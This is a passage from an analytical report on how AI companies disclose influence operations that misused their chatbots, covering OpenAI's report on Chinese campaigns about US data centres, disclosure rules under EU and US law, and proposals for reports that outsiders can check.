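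OpenAI gave the theory's supporters a documented case, though it did not start the theory. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, responded within a day. IANS's *China using ChatGPT to target US AI debate* (2026) quotes him as saying that Americans had legitimate questions about data centres and that China was trying to divide them, partly "by more disguised methods". OpenAI's evidence supports his claim about China, but the quoted statement doesn't mention how few people the campaign reached.

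Some headlines went much further. Hawkins (2026) titled an article on the technology site BGR "Fake Chinese Accounts Are Reportedly Poisoning Americans' Stance On Data Centers", and SlashGear's headline attributed a similar claim to OpenAI, which had reported nearly the opposite. PC Gamer said in its headline that the operation had "achieved basically nothing", but predicted that reports like OpenAI's would reinforce the story of foreign interference whatever they concluded. E&E News' *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* made the same prediction.

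Darren Linvill of Clemson University looked for a coordinated Chinese effort against American data centres and told NPR, "We haven't found much." He thought Chinese state media were more interested in promoting China's own data centres. He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but he thought China did not need them, because the opposition to American data centres came from real people with real opinions.

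OpenAI stated its low impact finding clearly and more than once, so it did not mislead anyone who read the report. But it devoted a whole report to two campaigns with almost no audience, on a subject that affects its business, during a political fight over that subject. The two cases would probably have attracted less attention in a longer report with a dozen others.

### Who publishes, and what outsiders can check

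OpenAI publishes more often than any other AI company, with at least ten reports between February 2024 and October 2026. The publishers differ even more in what they let outsiders examine than in how often they publish.

| Company | Publication record | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least ten reports since February 2024 | Some websites, invented names, screenshots and post texts, and usually a breakout rating |
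| Anthropic | Reports in March, August and November 2025 and September 2026 | Descriptions of tactics, counts of articles and accounts, some named targets, and ratings |
| Google | An AI Threat Tracker that covers influence operations alongside other misuse | Descriptions of how groups used Gemini and other tools |
| Meta | Threat reports on networks that it removed | Counts of accounts and followers, and an archive of removed content for researchers |
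| Twitter, now X | Regular datasets until Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 | The posts and identities of removed accounts |

Twitter's datasets were the most useful for measuring impact. Researchers used them to study the Internet Research Agency's effect on voters and on betting odds, and to find the Turkish network that had survived a takedown. They could disagree with Twitter because they had the posts, not just its summary. The other companies' reports would not allow a similar study of an AI-enabled operation. Meta's archive comes closest, but researchers need Meta's approval to use it, and it covers only Meta's services.

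An AI company would find it harder than Twitter did to release a dataset of this kind, because Twitter published posts that had already been public, while an AI company's most revealing evidence is private conversations with its chatbot. The company could still publish the material that reached the public.

Developers of open-weight models cannot publish equivalent reports because they have no prompts to investigate. A growing number of published cases from OpenAI therefore reflects how much OpenAI finds and discloses, and is a poor guide to which models operators prefer.

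### Would the law require disclosure?

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but Allmendinger and colleagues note that the reports go to the authorities, not the public. A general chatbot does not become high-risk because somebody uses it for propaganda. The Act's high-risk list does include systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. That might cover a platform that a contractor built for a covert campaign, but the contractor would then be the one responsible for reporting incidents.

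The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Only the last could plausibly include an influence operation, and a lawyer would have to show that deceiving the public had breached a specific obligation. The accompanying code of practice requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but not to publish cases.

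California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines reportable incidents more narrowly. It requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include injuries or deaths after someone steals a model's weights, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from causes such as weapons and cyberattacks. An influence operation would not qualify even if it decided an election. The public would see only anonymised totals of the incidents that developers do report.

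The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary, so it cannot legally require them to disclose an influence operation.

Europe's Digital Services Act may come closest to requiring disclosure, now that it lists ChatGPT as a very large search engine. The yearly risk assessments it requires must cover harm to elections and public debate, including harm from covert manipulation of the service. OpenAI could meet that duty with general statements about risk and no figures for any operation.

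American securities law also makes companies publish risks, but only those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues found that company filings had mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2 per cent of harms to society, including damage to public information and democratic processes. A fake newspaper that misleads Kenyan voters may cost an AI company nothing, so the company's investors have little reason to ask about it.

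Mandatory disclosure can change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. They also note that companies' cybersecurity disclosures once helped predict which ones would suffer a breach, but became less predictive after official guidance in 2011 led companies to mention the risk whether or not they were exposed. A law that only required AI companies to "report influence operations" could produce similar boilerplate, so it would have to specify what a report contains.

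### What a checkable report would contain

Outsiders can check a report only if it gives them something to look up and states how the investigators searched. Five items would cover most of what is missing:

- **Identifiers.** The names of accounts, pages, channels and websites, with archived copies, because platforms often delete the originals.
- **Number of cases.** How many influence operations the company investigated in the period, how many it acted against and how many it published.
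- **Share of outputs found.** How much text and how many images the operators generated, and how much of that the investigators found in public.
- **Search method.** Which platforms, languages and dates the investigators searched, and what they would have counted as breakout.
- **Corrections.** A public list of ratings that the company has changed, with the reason for each change.

Companies already provide some of this. OpenAI's account of Stop News gives follower and view counts and explains why it lowered the rating. OpenAI also sampled 36 Burke Institute articles and found that nearly all were copies. It gave the months in which they appeared, but not how many articles the site contained or how it chose the sample. A random sample would suggest that nearly the whole site was copied, but the result would be much weaker evidence of that if the investigators had picked articles that already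 looked suspicious.

The number of cases a company detected is the most valuable addition for judging selection, and publishing it creates almost no risk because a total identifies nobody. In the invented example, the company detected 31 operations and published ten. If it disclosed the total, readers would know that 21 were missing. An outside auditor who read those 21 files would find another 20 careless operations and one that had reached 50,000 people, the first sign that the published cases were not typical. The audit would still miss operations the company never detected, so it would complement the comparison of two companies' lists.

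The strongest objection to publishing identifiers is privacy. Operators hijack accounts that belong to real people, and investigators sometimes make mistakes. The Latin American staff of Dark Clark's front organisation apparently did not know whom they were working for, and a list of everyone connected with it could have ruined their reputations. Prompts can also contain dissidents' home addresses or private messages that the operators stole. A company can limit the harm by publicly naming websites and invented personas and sharing the rest only with vetted researchers. Numbers that are already public, such as an operation's follower counts, do not need this protection.

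Companies also worry about teaching operators how to avoid detection, which is reasonable because operators study enforcement. One of the work reports from the Data Center Bandwagon campaign analysed how Facebook catches coordinated accounts, and recommended keeping backups and running accounts separately. An operator who learned that investigators search for exact wording would reword every post.

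Some details are riskier to publish than others. Operators already know which accounts they ran and which were banned, so they learn little from a list of those accounts after a takedown, unless it also reveals that others escaped. They would learn more from a precise description of the signals that gave them away. A company could keep those signals private and still publish where it looked for posts, which is all readers need to judge a claim that nothing broke out. If even that seems too revealing while an investigation is open, the company could publish it a year later.
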